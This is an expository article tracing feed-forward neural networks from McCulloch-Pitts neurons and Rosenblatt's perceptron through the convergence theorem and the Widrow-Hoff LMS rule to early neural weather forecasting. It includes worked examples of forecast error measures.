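# Feed-forward networks and forecasting, from Rosenblatt's perceptron to modern multilayer models

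## What a feed-forward network computes and what a forecast is

A feed-forward neural network is a mathematical function made of many small functions, called units, arranged in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, which move only forward, and the last layer gives the output. A forecast is an estimate of a value that nobody has observed yet. In time-series forecasting, the estimate rests mainly on past values of the same quantity. For example, a forecaster might estimate next month's sales from the sales of earlier months.

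The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a learning machine with one layer of adjustable weights, in 1958, and engineers tried related devices on weather forecasting in the 1960s. A single layer can compute only a limited range of functions, and research declined around 1970. It recovered in the 1980s, when back-propagation gave researchers a practical way to train networks with several layers. In 1989, researchers proved that such networks can approximate any continuous function, and forecasters cited this result as a reason to use them. Recurrent, convolutional and attention-based designs later displaced the plain network for a time, but multilayer models returned to forecasting around 2019 and remain in use in 2026.

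### Units and layers

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight, adds up the products together with one more number, the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), or in short y = f(w·x + b).

A unit with inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1, and bias 0.3 computes the sum 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 + 0.3 = 0.3, then applies f to it. If f is a step function, which gives 1 for a positive sum and 0 otherwise, the output is 1. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for a sum z, is a smoothed step and gives about 0.57. The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so it gives 0.3. If the second input rises from 1 to 2, the sum falls to −0.7 and the three outputs become 0, about 0.33 and 0.

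A layer is a set of units that share the same inputs but have their own weights and biases. If each row of a matrix W holds one unit's weights and the vector b holds the biases, the layer computes h = f(Wx + b), where f acts on each sum separately. The next layer takes h as its input. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a network with at least one hidden layer of nonlinear units, in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the layer before.

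The activation function has to be nonlinear for the extra layers to matter. Suppose two layers only form weighted sums. The first computes W₁x + b₁ and the second computes

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂),

which is again one matrix times x plus one bias. With a single input, 3(2x + 1) + 4 is just 6x + 7. A hundred linear layers collapse in the same way. Put a ReLU between the two steps and the result is 3·max(0, 2x + 1) + 4, which stays flat at 4 until x reaches −0.5 and then climbs with slope 6. No single linear layer produces that bend. Two ReLU units, one receiving x and the other −x, add up to the absolute value of x.

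A feed-forward network has no memory, so the same input gives the same output whatever came before it. In a recurrent network, units also receive their own earlier outputs: h_t = f(Wx_t + Uh_{t−1} + b), where U is a second matrix of weights. The output at time t therefore depends on x_t and, through h_{t−1}, on every earlier input.

### The neuron of 1943 and Hebb's idea

The unit comes from a model of the nerve cell. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, started from the fact that a neuron either fires or does not, and matched each firing to a proposition that is true or false at a given moment. In their model, a neuron fires when enough of its excitatory synapses were active one time step earlier, but a single active inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing. The wiring never changes.

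Such neurons can compute logical functions. In the notation above, with a step function and inputs of 0 or 1, a unit with two weights of 1 and a bias of −0.5 computes "A or B". With a bias of −1.5, it computes "A and B". Weights of 1 and −1 with a bias of −0.5 give "A but not B". McCulloch and Pitts did not use adjustable numerical weights, but in their model one neuron could place several synapses on another, which amounts to a fixed whole-number weight. They also proved that the nets can compute the same things, perhaps with a different delay, if an inhibitory synapse raises the threshold, as a negative weight does, instead of vetoing firing.

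McCulloch and Pitts called feed-forward networks "nets without circles" and proved that every such net corresponds to a logical expression about which input neurons fired at which earlier moments. Conversely, every expression of that kind has a net, provided it is false when no input fires, since an unexcited neuron does not fire. They illustrated this with a skin illusion in which a cold object causes a sensation of heat if it touches the skin only for a moment, but only cold if the contact lasts longer. Their net signals heat if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago and not two steps ago. It signals cold if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. The net can respond to a pattern in time without loops because delays bring a fixed stretch of the past to the same neuron at the same moment. Forecasters use the same method when they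 feed past values to a feed-forward network. In nets with circles, activity can go round a loop indefinitely, so the present state may depend on events at any distance in the past.

McCulloch and Pitts described learning as the formation of new synapses, but chiefly to prove that a net with changing synapses has an equivalent with fixed synapses and loops. They gave no procedure for selecting the right connections from experience, so the designer of a net had to derive the wiring from the logic.

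The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb made changes in the connections between cells central to his theory of learning. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), he proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth or metabolic change makes it more effective at doing so. The Canadian Association for Neuroscience's *Donald Olding Hebb* reproduces the passage. Brown (2020), in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, traces the idea to Hebb's 1932 master's thesis, and Brown (2026), in *The influence of Cajal and Lorente de Nó*, adds that Hebb acknowledged similar earlier proposals.

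Hebb described his proposal about brains in words, and modellers later turned it into arithmetic. *The Hebb Legacy* calls the result the most basic algorithm for adjusting the weights of an artificial network. In its simplest form, the change in a weight is η × x × y, where x is the input, y is the unit's output and η is a small positive number that controls how fast the weight changes. With x = y = 1 and η = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.6. If activity is always 0 or 1, weights can never decrease, and the rule does not compare the output with a correct answer. Rosenblatt's learning rule of 1958 and its successors made that comparison. Forecasting needs this comparison, which is possible because the correct answer eventually becomes known.

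### Series, windows and simple forecasts

A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time; from here on, y_t stands for the value at time t and ŷ_t for a forecast of it. The forecaster chooses how many past values to use, the lookback window, and how many steps ahead the forecast must reach, the horizon. Suppose a shop's monthly sales were

10, 12, 11, 13, 12, 14, 13, 16.

The first six months are the training period, which the forecaster can use to estimate whatever the method needs. The last two are the test period, which the forecaster does not look at until the forecasts are ready. The separation matters because a flexible method can overfit, meaning that it fits the accidents of the training data and then does badly on new data. Statisticians therefore distinguish residuals, which are errors on the training data, from forecast errors, which are errors on data not used for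 fitting.

The naive forecast repeats the last known value, so it gives 14 for both test months. It needs little computation and no training, and any more elaborate method ought to beat it. However, a single unusual month can distort the forecast. At the other extreme, the average of all past values is steady but slow to reflect changes. *Exponential Smoothing*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes this as a choice between high variance and possible bias, and presents smoothing as a method in between.

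Simple exponential smoothing keeps a running level and moves it part of the way towards each new observation: level_t = α·y_t + (1 − α)·level_{t−1}, with α between 0 and 1. The latest level is the forecast for every future step. With α = 0.5 and a starting level of 10, the shop's levels run 10, 11, 11, 12, 12, 13, so the forecast for both test months is 13. MathWorld's *Exponential Smoothing* expands the recurrence to show that the value j steps back has weight α(1 − α)^j, here 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. Because each level depends on the previous one, exponential smoothing is, in network terms, a single linear unit with a loop.

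Linear autoregression predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the previous ones, plus a constant. With two past values,

ŷ_t = c + w₁y_{t−1} + w₂y_{t−2}.

This is a unit without an activation function. Its weights have to come from the data, and the way to get them is to slide a window along the training period. Each position of the window gives one example, with the values inside as the input and the value just after as the answer:

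| Input (older, newer) | Answer |
|---|---|
| 10, 12 | 11 |
| 12, 11 | 13 |
| 11, 13 | 12 |
| 13, 12 | 14 |

Forecasting has become a supervised learning problem, which means finding a function that maps inputs to known answers. Least squares, the method that picks the weights with the smallest sum of squared errors, gives c = 1, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 here. The fit is exact only because these made-up sales rise by one every two months during training. The forecast for the seventh month is 1 + 0 × 14 + 1 × 12 = 13. The forecast for the eighth month needs the seventh month's sales, which are not yet known, so the model uses its own forecast of 13 instead and gets 1 + 0 × 13 + 1 × 14 = 15.

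The function does not have to be a weighted sum. Packt's *Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* states the general problem as finding an f such that y_t = f(y_{t−1}, …, y_{t−p}), where p is the length of the window. If f is an MLP, the result is a nonlinear autoregression. *Neural network models*, a set of forecasting notes, states that a network without hidden units is equivalent to the linear model.

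A network can also forecast several steps at once. With two output units and a horizon of two, the first window above has the answer (11, 13) instead of 11, and the model does not have to take its own forecasts as inputs. This leaves one fewer example, because the last window's answer would include a value from the test period. In general, a series of T values gives T − L − H + 1 examples for a lookback window of L and a horizon of H.

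Short series are hard for networks because they provide few examples for fitting many weights and biases. An MLP with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 adjustable numbers: six weights and three biases in the hidden layer, and three weights and a bias at the output. The shop's training period has only four examples, which carry less information than four separate ones would because they overlap. Many settings of the 13 numbers fit all four exactly but give different forecasts for the next month. The window also limits the network's memory, because a feed-forward network with a window of two months cannot respond to anything that happened three months ago.

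### Measuring the error

The forecast error is the observed value minus the forecast, e_t = y_t − ŷ_t. Four summaries of it recur in the literature.

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of e² over the test period. Squaring gives large errors a disproportionate share of the total. The MSE is in squared units of the data, and its square root (RMSE) is in the original units.

The normalised root mean squared error (NRMSE) divides the RMSE by a measure of the data's size so that series in different units can be compared. Writers use different divisors. The table below uses the standard deviation of the test values, so always forecasting the test period's average would give an NRMSE of 1.

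The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) divides each absolute error by the average size of the observation and the forecast, (|y| + |ŷ|)/2, and reports the mean of these ratios as a percentage. It ranges from 0% to 200%.

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the mean absolute error on the test period by the mean absolute error of one-step naive forecasts on the training period. Hyndman and Koehler (2006) introduced it in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. For the shop, the naive training errors are 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, with a mean of 1.6. A MASE of 2 means that the test errors are on average about twice as large as these training errors. A MASE above 1 at a long horizon does not necessarily mean the forecasts are poor, because the naive forecasts predict only one step ahead.

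| Method | Forecasts for 13, 16 | MSE | NRMSE | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 14, 14 | 2.5 | 1.05 | 10.37% | 0.94 |
| Exponential smoothing | 13, 13 | 4.5 | 1.41 | 10.34% | 0.94 |
| Linear autoregression | 13, 15 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 3.23% | 0.31 |

The first two rows show that the ranking of two forecasts can depend on the measure. The naive errors are −1 and 2, and the smoothing errors are 0 and 3. Both forecasts have the same mean absolute error, so they tie on MASE. The naive forecast is well ahead on MSE, because squaring gives more weight to the smoothing forecast's error of 3. Smoothing is slightly better on sMAPE. The divisor matters as much. The naive forecast's NRMSE of 1.05 would be 0.53 if divided by the range of the test values and 0.11 if divided by their mean. NRMSE figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers normalise in the same way.

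Despite its name, sMAPE is not symmetric. If the true value is 100, a forecast of 150 scores 40% and a forecast of 50 scores about 67%, though both miss by 50. It is also unstable when the true value is near zero, because the forecast is then likely to be small too, which again makes the divisor tiny (see the textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy*). Some versions omit the absolute values in the denominator and can be negative. Hyndman and Koehler recommended against sMAPE for such reasons and proposed MASE as the standard. MASE fails only when the training series never changes, which makes its divisor zero.

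Scaling matters most when a study averages over many series, because otherwise a series measured in millions outweighs one measured in single digits. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, judged RMSE unreliable for comparing accuracy across series and cited a comparison over 1,001 series in which five series dominated the ranking.

Training a network also requires an error measure, usually MSE. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes, and the one with the lowest expected absolute error is the median. The two can differ widely on skewed data, such as sales with occasional large orders, so a model trained to minimise squared error will score worse than it could on MASE, which is based on absolute error. The best forecast for sMAPE is harder to determine, and R-bloggers' *Are you sure you're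 precise?* (2019) calls it "a complete mystery".

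## Rosenblatt's perceptron and the proof that it learns

Hebb explained learning as changes in connections, but nobody could calculate from his account how well a given network would learn. Rosenblatt, who worked at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, wanted a theory that allowed such calculations. The Office of Naval Research, a US Navy agency, funded the work.

### The 1958 paper

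In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) asked how a brain stores information and how that information affects what the brain later recognises. He assumed that memory consists of connections that favour one response over another, with no stored copy of the original stimulus. He called a hypothetical nervous system or machine of this kind a perceptron.

Rosenblatt used probability theory where McCulloch and Pitts had used symbolic logic. Symbolic logic suits a theorist who knows every connection in a network, but Rosenblatt assumed that the wiring of a newborn brain is largely random and differs from one animal to the next. The theorist then knows only a few averages, such as the number of connections per unit. Rosenblatt's results are therefore probabilities, such as the chance that a perceptron of a certain size gives the right response after a certain number of stimuli.

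A perceptron for images has three kinds of unit. Sensory units (S-units) form a retina and switch on when light falls on them. Each association unit (A-unit) receives excitatory and inhibitory signals from a random selection of S-units, and fires if their sum reaches a threshold. Response units (R-units) produce the output, and each receives signals from many A-units, called its source set. The A-units lie between input and output like a hidden layer, but their incoming connections never change. Learning changes only the "value" of each A-unit, meaning the strength of the signals it sends. When two responses compete, the one whose source set sends the stronger signal wins.

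Rosenblatt compared three schemes for changing the values. In the alpha scheme, an A-unit gains a fixed amount each time it is active, and keeps it. In the beta scheme, a source set gains a fixed total, which its active units share. In the gamma scheme, active units gain what the inactive units in the same source set lose, so the set's total never changes. Suppose two of ten units in a source set are active. The alpha scheme adds 1 to each of the two. The beta scheme, with a fixed total of 1, adds 0.5 to each. The gamma scheme adds 1 to each and takes 0.25 from each of the other eight. Rosenblatt calculated that the gamma scheme does best when some responses have more training stimuli than others.

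He also calculated when a perceptron would generalise. If the stimuli are random scatterings of light with arbitrary labels, the perceptron can learn the labels of some of them, but its accuracy on these falls as the number of stimuli grows, and it does no better than chance on new ones. It can generalise if each response goes with a class of similar shapes, provided that an A-unit that fires for one square is more likely than average to fire for another square and less likely than average to fire for a circle. Accuracy on new shapes then approaches the same limit as accuracy on familiar ones, and adding A-units brings that limit closer to 100%.

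Rosenblatt's 1958 network was only partly feed-forward. Signals ran forward as far as the A-units, but the connections between A-units and R-units ran both ways. In most of the systems he analysed, an active response inhibited every A-unit outside its own source set, which suppressed competing responses. His analysis left out time, but he wrote that a perceptron could learn sequences if stimuli left a lasting trace, such as a changed threshold, so that activity at one moment depended partly on the moment before.

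The paper does not contain the learning rule that textbooks now teach as "the perceptron". The nearest thing in it is a trial-and-error scheme in which values can fall as well as rise. The experimenter rewards a correct response and punishes a wrong one. Reward raises the values of active A-units that feed an "on" response and lowers those that feed an "off" response, and punishment does the reverse. If a response ought to be on, the values of the active A-units that feed it rise whether it is on and rewarded or off and punished. The direction of change depends only on the right answer, so the values keep changing after the response has become correct.

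### The error-correction rule

The rule of making no change after a correct response came from the laboratory's later reports. The Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1960) lists one, *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Procedures in Simple Perceptrons*, dated 15 February 1960. A manual of the same date, by Hay, Lynch and Smith (1960), explains how to train the laboratory's machine by "error correction", which means changing its memory only after a wrong response. Rosenblatt (1961) formally defined the procedure in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, where the sign of the change depends on the direction of the error.

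In modern notation, x is the list of inputs to the response unit, with an extra input fixed at 1 whose weight serves as the bias. The right answer y is +1 or −1, and the unit's output is the sign of w·x. If y(w·x) is positive, the output is right and the weights stay as they are. Otherwise,

w ← w + yx.

This raises y(w·x) for that example by the squared length of x, which moves the sum towards the correct side of zero, though one correction may not be enough.

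The logical function "A or B" illustrates the rule. The four examples are (0, 0) with answer −1, and (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) with answer +1. The weights start at zero, a sum of exactly zero counts as a mistake, and the examples repeat in the same order. The table lists only the mistakes.

| Correction | Input (A, B) | Right answer | Sum before | Weight of A, weight of B, bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
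| 1 | 0, 0 | −1 | 0 | 0, 0, −1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | +1 | −1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | +1 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | −1 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 5 | 0, 0 | −1 | 0 | 1, 1, −1 |
| 6 | 0, 1 | +1 | 0 | 1, 2, 0 |
| 7 | 0, 0 | −1 | 0 | 1, 2, −1 |
| 8 | 1, 0 | +1 | 0 | 2, 2, 0 |
| 9 | 0, 0 | −1 | 0 | 2, 2, −1 |

The perceptron makes no mistakes on its sixth pass through the examples, so learning stops. The final weights and bias are twice the hand-picked ones given earlier for this function, so they define the same boundary.

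Learning can fail unless reinforcement stops after a correct response, as Rosenblatt showed in 1961 with two stimuli. The first activates A-units 1 and 2 and should give +1, and the second activates A-units 2 and 3 and should give −1. Suppose the trainer reinforces the right answer every time, whatever the response, and shows the first stimulus ten times as often as the second. After ten showings of the first and one of the second, the three A-units have values of 10, 9 and −1. The second stimulus now produces 9 − 1 = 8, which has the wrong sign, and more training makes it worse. Error correction, which changes the values only after a wrong response, needs just two changes to reach 1, 0 and −1, which give the right response to both stimuli. The trial-and-error scheme of 1958 also reinforces correct responses, so it can fail in the same way.

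### The convergence theorem

Rosenblatt's 1961 report states that error correction always reaches a solution in finite time if one exists, a theorem it calls fundamental to the theory of perceptrons. In a footnote, Rosenblatt admits that his original proof was not rigorous and credits H. D. Block, R. D. Joseph and H. Kesten with improvements. Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, recalled that early statements of the theorem were unclear enough to make "reasonable men" doubt it. He had presented a much shorter proof at a symposium in April 1962. Block published a proof the same year, and later writers commonly credit both, as *Learning to Predict Combinatorial Structures* (2009) does. Novikoff also acknowledged that Shmuel Agmon had proved convergence for similar procedures in 1954, in work on linear inequalities.

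The usual modern statement of the theorem uses R, the length of the longest input vector, and γ, the margin. Let w\* be a weight vector of length 1 that classifies every example correctly. Then γ is the smallest value of y(w\*·x) over all the examples, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Starting from zero weights, the rule makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, whatever the order of the examples.

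The proof follows two numbers as mistakes accumulate.

The first is w·w\*, which measures how far the weights have moved in the direction of the solution. Each correction adds y(x·w\*), which is at least γ by definition, so after T mistakes w·w\* is at least Tγ.

The second is the squared length of w. A correction changes it to

‖w + yx‖² = ‖w‖² + 2y(w·x) + ‖x‖².

The middle term is zero or negative, because the rule corrects w only when y(w·x) is not positive. The last term is at most R². After T mistakes, ‖w‖² is therefore at most TR², so the length of w is at most R√T.

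Since w\* has length 1, w·w\* cannot exceed the length of w (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). This gives

Tγ ≤ w·w\* ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ R√T,

and dividing by γ√T and squaring gives T ≤ (R/γ)².

Progress towards the solution grows at least in proportion to T, while the length of the weights grows at most in proportion to √T, so the mistakes must eventually stop. In the "A or B" example, the longest input is (1, 1, 1), so R² = 3. The best w\* is (2, 2, −1)/3, which gives a margin of 1/3. The bound is therefore 3 × 9 = 27 mistakes, and the rule made nine mistakes.

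Novikoff's version allows any starting weights and derives the contradiction between the two growth rates without writing the bound as (R/γ)². *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) is among the works that state it in that form. The ratio makes sense as a measure of difficulty because rescaling all the inputs leaves it unchanged, while halving the margin quadruples the bound. The bound depends on neither the number of inputs, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out, nor the number of examples. Theorists still rely on this property. *Learning Depth-3 Circuits with Polynomial Savings* (2026) includes the theorem as a lemma and stresses that the bound does not depend on the number of dimensions.

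### What the theorem assumes

The proof's main assumption is that the examples are linearly separable, with a margin above zero. In a perceptron this condition applies to the outputs of the A-units, so the random wiring can determine whether a solution exists. Rosenblatt proved in 1961 that a perceptron exists that can represent every classification of on/off images, but his construction has one A-unit for each possible image. A retina of 400 sensors would need 2⁴⁰⁰ units, a 121-digit number. He also proved that if the stimuli outnumber the A-units, at least one classification of them has no solution. The 1969 critique by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert centred on simple functions that a single layer cannot compute, of which XOR is the best known.

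The trainer must also keep showing each example until the rule gets it right. The theorem limits the number of mistakes, not the number of showings. But if the trainer goes through a fixed set repeatedly, every pass except the last contains a mistake, so the limit on mistakes also limits the passes. The weights must be free to grow as large as they need to. In the gamma learning scheme the total value never changes, and Rosenblatt found that a perceptron using it may be unable to reach a solution that exists. For instance, if every stimulus calls for the response +1 and all values start at zero, the total would have to rise to reach a solution.

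The bound also covers new examples, but only if the same w\* classifies them correctly and with the same margin. Nobody can check that in advance. This is the main difficulty for a forecaster, because the boundary that separated past examples may not separate future ones.

If the data are not separable, the rule never settles. For example, a good month at a shop might be followed by a rise in sales half the time and a fall the other half. With a single input of 1 and answers that alternate between +1 and −1, a weight that starts at 0 moves to 1, then back to 0, and so on, and the output is wrong every time. Such contradictions are normal in forecasting, where similar pasts often lead to different outcomes. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (2013) treats non-separable data as the typical case in real problems.

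A weaker guarantee survives. *Online Learning with Pairwise Loss Functions* (2013) gives a short proof that, for any weight vector u of length 1 and any γ above zero, the number of mistakes is at most

((R + √(γD)) / γ)².

Here D is the sum of the shortfalls, where each example contributes γ − y(u·x) if that is positive and zero otherwise. With separable data and a suitable u, D is zero and the formula becomes (R/γ)² again. For the shop, with u = 1 and γ = 1, the 50 falls over 100 months contribute 2 each, so D = 100 and the bound is (1 + 10)² = 121, while the rule actually makes 100 mistakes. The bound therefore grows with the length of the data, and *Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins* (2026) describes the same growth for perceptrons that choose among several classes. The bound limits how much worse the rule can do than a good fixed set of weights, but it does not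 guarantee that the weights will ever stop changing. The least-mean-squares rule of the same period was designed to make the average squared error small instead, which is a meaningful target even for contradictory data.

### The 1958 demonstration and the press

The public heard of the perceptron before the error-correction rule was published. Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network* places the first demonstration at the United States Weather Bureau in Washington on 7 July 1958. An IBM 704, a five-ton general-purpose computer, simulated the perceptron, which learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right, a task unrelated to weather.

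The newspapers went much further. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes a *New York Times* headline of 13 July 1958, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", and applies it to the room-sized machine with 400 light sensors. That machine did not yet exist; the Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) estimated that month that the pilot model was about a year from completion. Rosenblatt complained in 1961 that the popular press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. He thought the coverage had turned scientists against the programme, though he also blamed the lack of rigour in the first reports on it.

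The boldest claim in the press came from the Navy and Rosenblatt himself. The Navy's 1958 newsletter announced that Rosenblatt had proven the concept of a system that could recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". Rosenblatt (1958) used the same phrase in an article for the laboratory's magazine, *Research Trends*, about a machine he thought would soon exist. The evidence in that article is more modest. For a perceptron with 100 A-units in each source set, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, he calculated a 92% chance of a correct response to a shape from the training set and 85% for a new one. An experimenter had to force the correct response during training. Without this, he wrote, this kind of perceptron ended up giving the same response to everything.

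Self-teaching needed a different version of the perceptron, in which values decayed over time. Rosenblatt reported that simulations of it on the IBM 704 had learned to separate two dissimilar classes without any information about right and wrong. By 1961 he had narrowed this claim considerably, writing in his report that elementary perceptrons do not, in general, sort stimuli by similarity except under "highly restrictive" conditions. He placed his hopes in networks with connections between the A-units. In the 1958 paper he had also described a limit that the headlines left out. A perceptron could learn to name an object on the left, but naming the object to the left of a square was generally too difficult, because that requires recognising a relation.

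### The Mark I

The perceptron machine, the Mark I, was demonstrated to the press on 23 June 1960 (SNAC, *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, Inc. MARK I Perceptron press conference records, 1960*). A camera projected a pattern onto a 20 × 20 array of light-sensitive resistors, which sent signals through a board of effectively random wiring to 512 A-units. These fed eight R-units, whose on/off responses allowed 256 combinations, though according to the Navy's 1960 newsletter, making full use of them would take many more A-units.

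In the memory that Hay and colleagues describe, each A-unit had a small electric motor that turned a potentiometer, a variable resistor whose position set the A-unit's output between −11 and +11 volts. In error-correction training, the operator showed a pattern, looked for R-units in the wrong state and closed a switch for each. The motors of the active A-units then ran until the response changed, while the operator checked every few seconds. The correction was therefore as large as the error required, whereas the modern rule adds a fixed step. Rosenblatt's 1961 theorem covers both procedures. A motor shaft took about 16 minutes to make a full revolution even at the highest voltage, and erasing the memory before a new experiment took some 20 minutes.

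At the 1960 demonstration, the Mark I identified the 26 letters of a single typeface without error. According to the Office of Naval Research, it had reached that level after 40 exposures to each letter, or 1,040 in all. This appears to be accuracy on the training letters, so it is comparable to residuals, not forecast errors. When the researchers added letters from other typefaces, accuracy was 79%, compared with the 4% expected from guessing. In a simulation, the trainer gave the wrong answer 30% of the time while teaching the perceptron to tell E from X. After somewhat longer training, the perceptron made no errors. Random dots over the letters lowered accuracy but left it well above chance.

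Rosenblatt told the newsletter that the Mark I could perform only the simplest pattern recognition and was of interest for its principles. Engineers at the laboratory still looked for uses. Murray (1961), in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, reported preliminary experiments in which the machine learned simple graphic forms. The eventual aim was to analyze photographs. Rosenblatt insisted in 1961 that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model", and left the inventors of recognition machines free to apply its principles where they proved useful.

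## Adaline and the first neural weather forecasts

In 1960, Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, and his doctoral student Marcian Hoff built a learning machine with prediction in mind. *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (Widrow and Hoff, 1960) describes a long tape of ones and zeros cut into strips of 25 digits. The strips are sorted into two piles by their last digit, which is then removed. Any rule that uses the remaining 24 digits to tell which pile a strip belongs to can also predict the next digit, so prediction is a kind of classification. A table of all possible 24-digit strips would have 2²⁴ rows, or about 16.8 million, and a hundred strips would fill at most 100 of them. Widrow and Hoff instead used a weighted sum, which gives an answer for every row after training on a few.

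Their machine, Adaline (for "adaptive linear"), was about the size of a lunch pail. It had a 4 × 4 array of toggle switches, each giving +1 or −1, and 17 weights, including the bias. The operator set a pattern on the switches, read the error from a meter and adjusted the weights by turning knobs.

### The least-mean-squares rule

Rosenblatt's error-correction rule uses only the sign of the weighted sum. Widrow and Hoff measured the error before the threshold, as the distance between the sum itself and the desired answer. Let s = w·x be the sum, bias included, and let d be the desired answer. The error is e = d − s, and its square changes with each weight w_j at the rate

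∂(e²)/∂w_j = 2e × ∂e/∂w_j = −2e·x_j.

Moving every weight a little way in the opposite direction reduces the squared error. This gives the least-mean-squares (LMS) rule,

w ← w + η e x,

where η is a small positive step size that absorbs the factor of 2. Strictly, the slope of the mean squared error is an average over all the examples. Widrow and Hoff used one example at a time, which gives a noisy estimate of that slope but requires no memory except the weights. The same derivation would fail after the threshold, because a step function is flat everywhere except at its jump and so gives no slope to follow.

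The unit from the first section has inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1, and bias 0.3, so its sum is 0.3. If the desired answer is +1, the output already has the right sign and the perceptron rule changes nothing. The LMS rule still adjusts the weights and bias, because the sum is 0.7 below the desired answer. With η = 0.1, the weights increase by 0.1 × 0.7 × 2 = 0.14 and 0.1 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.07, and the bias increases by 0.07. The new values are 0.64, −0.93 and 0.37, the new sum is 0.72, and the squared error falls from 0.49 to about 0.08.

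An update multiplies the error on its own example by 1 − η‖x‖², where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared inputs. On the Adaline machine, ‖x‖² was always 17, so the operator could remove the whole error by changing each weight by one seventeenth of the error. If η‖x‖² exceeds 2, the error grows with each repetition. McGahan and Treado's 1964 thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Pattern Recognition and Classification Using Adaptive Linear Neuron Devices*, gives the same limits of 0 and 2 for its version of the rule.

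The difference between the LMS and perceptron rules matters most when the data contradict each other, because the perceptron rule then never settles. Suppose that in the earlier shop example, where the only input is 1, sales rise 70% of the time and fall 30% of the time, in random order. The perceptron's weight spends about 62% of the time at 1, 27% at 0 and 11% at −1, so it is wrong about 53% of the time. Under the LMS rule with a small step, the weight settles near 0.4, the average of the answers. The output is then +1 and is wrong 30% of the time, the lowest error rate possible with this input. With this single constant input, the LMS rule becomes w ← (1 − η)w + ηd, which is simple exponential smoothing.

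Unlike the perceptron rule, the LMS rule can misclassify examples that a line separates, as McGahan and Treado showed with a diagram. For instance, suppose inputs of 0, 1, 2 and 12 have the answers −1, −1, +1 and +1. Any boundary between 1 and 2 classifies all four correctly, but the least-squares line is about 0.14x − 0.53, which is negative at x = 2 and so gets that example wrong. The distant point at 12 tilts the line because a sum far above +1 counts as an error even though its sign is right. Widrow and Hoff argued that a smaller squared error also means fewer wrong classifications, but they assumed that the errors follow a bell curve around zero.

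### An autoregression that keeps learning

Without its threshold, Adaline is a linear autoregression when its inputs are past values of the series it predicts. Widrow and Hoff described this arrangement in the same report. A tapped delay line, a chain of elements that each delay the signal by one time step, supplies the latest values, and their weighted sum estimates the next one. Widrow and Hoff compared the predictor to a worker and the mechanism that adjusts its weights to a boss.

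The shop's autoregression in the first section, ŷ_t = 1 + 0·y_{t−1} + 1·y_{t−2}, kept the weights from its training period. The LMS rule instead updates them after each new observation. The forecast for the seventh month was correct, so the weights stay the same, but the forecast of 15 for the eighth month was 1 too low. The inputs were 13, 14 and the constant 1. With η = 0.001, the two weights become 0.013 and 1.014 and the constant becomes 1.001. The forecast for the ninth month is then 1.001 + 0.013 × 16 + 1.014 × 13 ≈ 14.4, where the old weights would have given 14. The step has to be this small because ‖x‖² is 366 here. With the η of 0.1 used above, a single update would change the error for the same inputs from 1 to −35.6.

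A model that keeps adjusting its weights can follow a series whose behaviour changes, but it also reacts to noise. Widrow and Hoff measured this effect as "misadjustment", the extra mean squared error as a fraction of the smallest error possible with fixed weights. If the operator removes the whole error at each step, their formula gives a misadjustment of 50%. Halving each correction halves the misadjustment and doubles the time the machine takes to learn.

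They also had a formula for training on a fixed set of N examples until the weights settle. The misadjustment is then the number of weights, including the bias, divided by N. To test it, they made 100 noisy 3 × 3 patterns of the letters X, T, C and J. An Adaline trained on all 100 made 12 errors. In each of four trials, they then trained it on ten randomly chosen patterns and tested it on all 100. It made 25, 19, 20 and 28 errors, an average misadjustment of 91.5% against a predicted 100%. This was an early measurement of overfitting, and it led to a rule of thumb that a classifier needs several times as many training patterns as it has inputs.

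### Rain in the San Francisco Bay Area

Widrow's group soon applied Adalines to weather forecasting. Stanford Magazine's *Trailblazer of Computers That Learn* mentions a 1963 film by the California Academy of Sciences in which Widrow used Adaline and its successors to transcribe speech and forecast rain. M. J. C. Hu, a member of the group, wrote a Stanford report on the forecasting system that year. In 1964 Hu and H. E. Root published *An Adaptive Data Processing System for Weather Forecasting* in the *Journal of Applied Meteorology*. Later papers, including *A Soft Computing technique in rainfall forecasting*, a review of neural networks in meteorology, treat this work as the beginning of the field.

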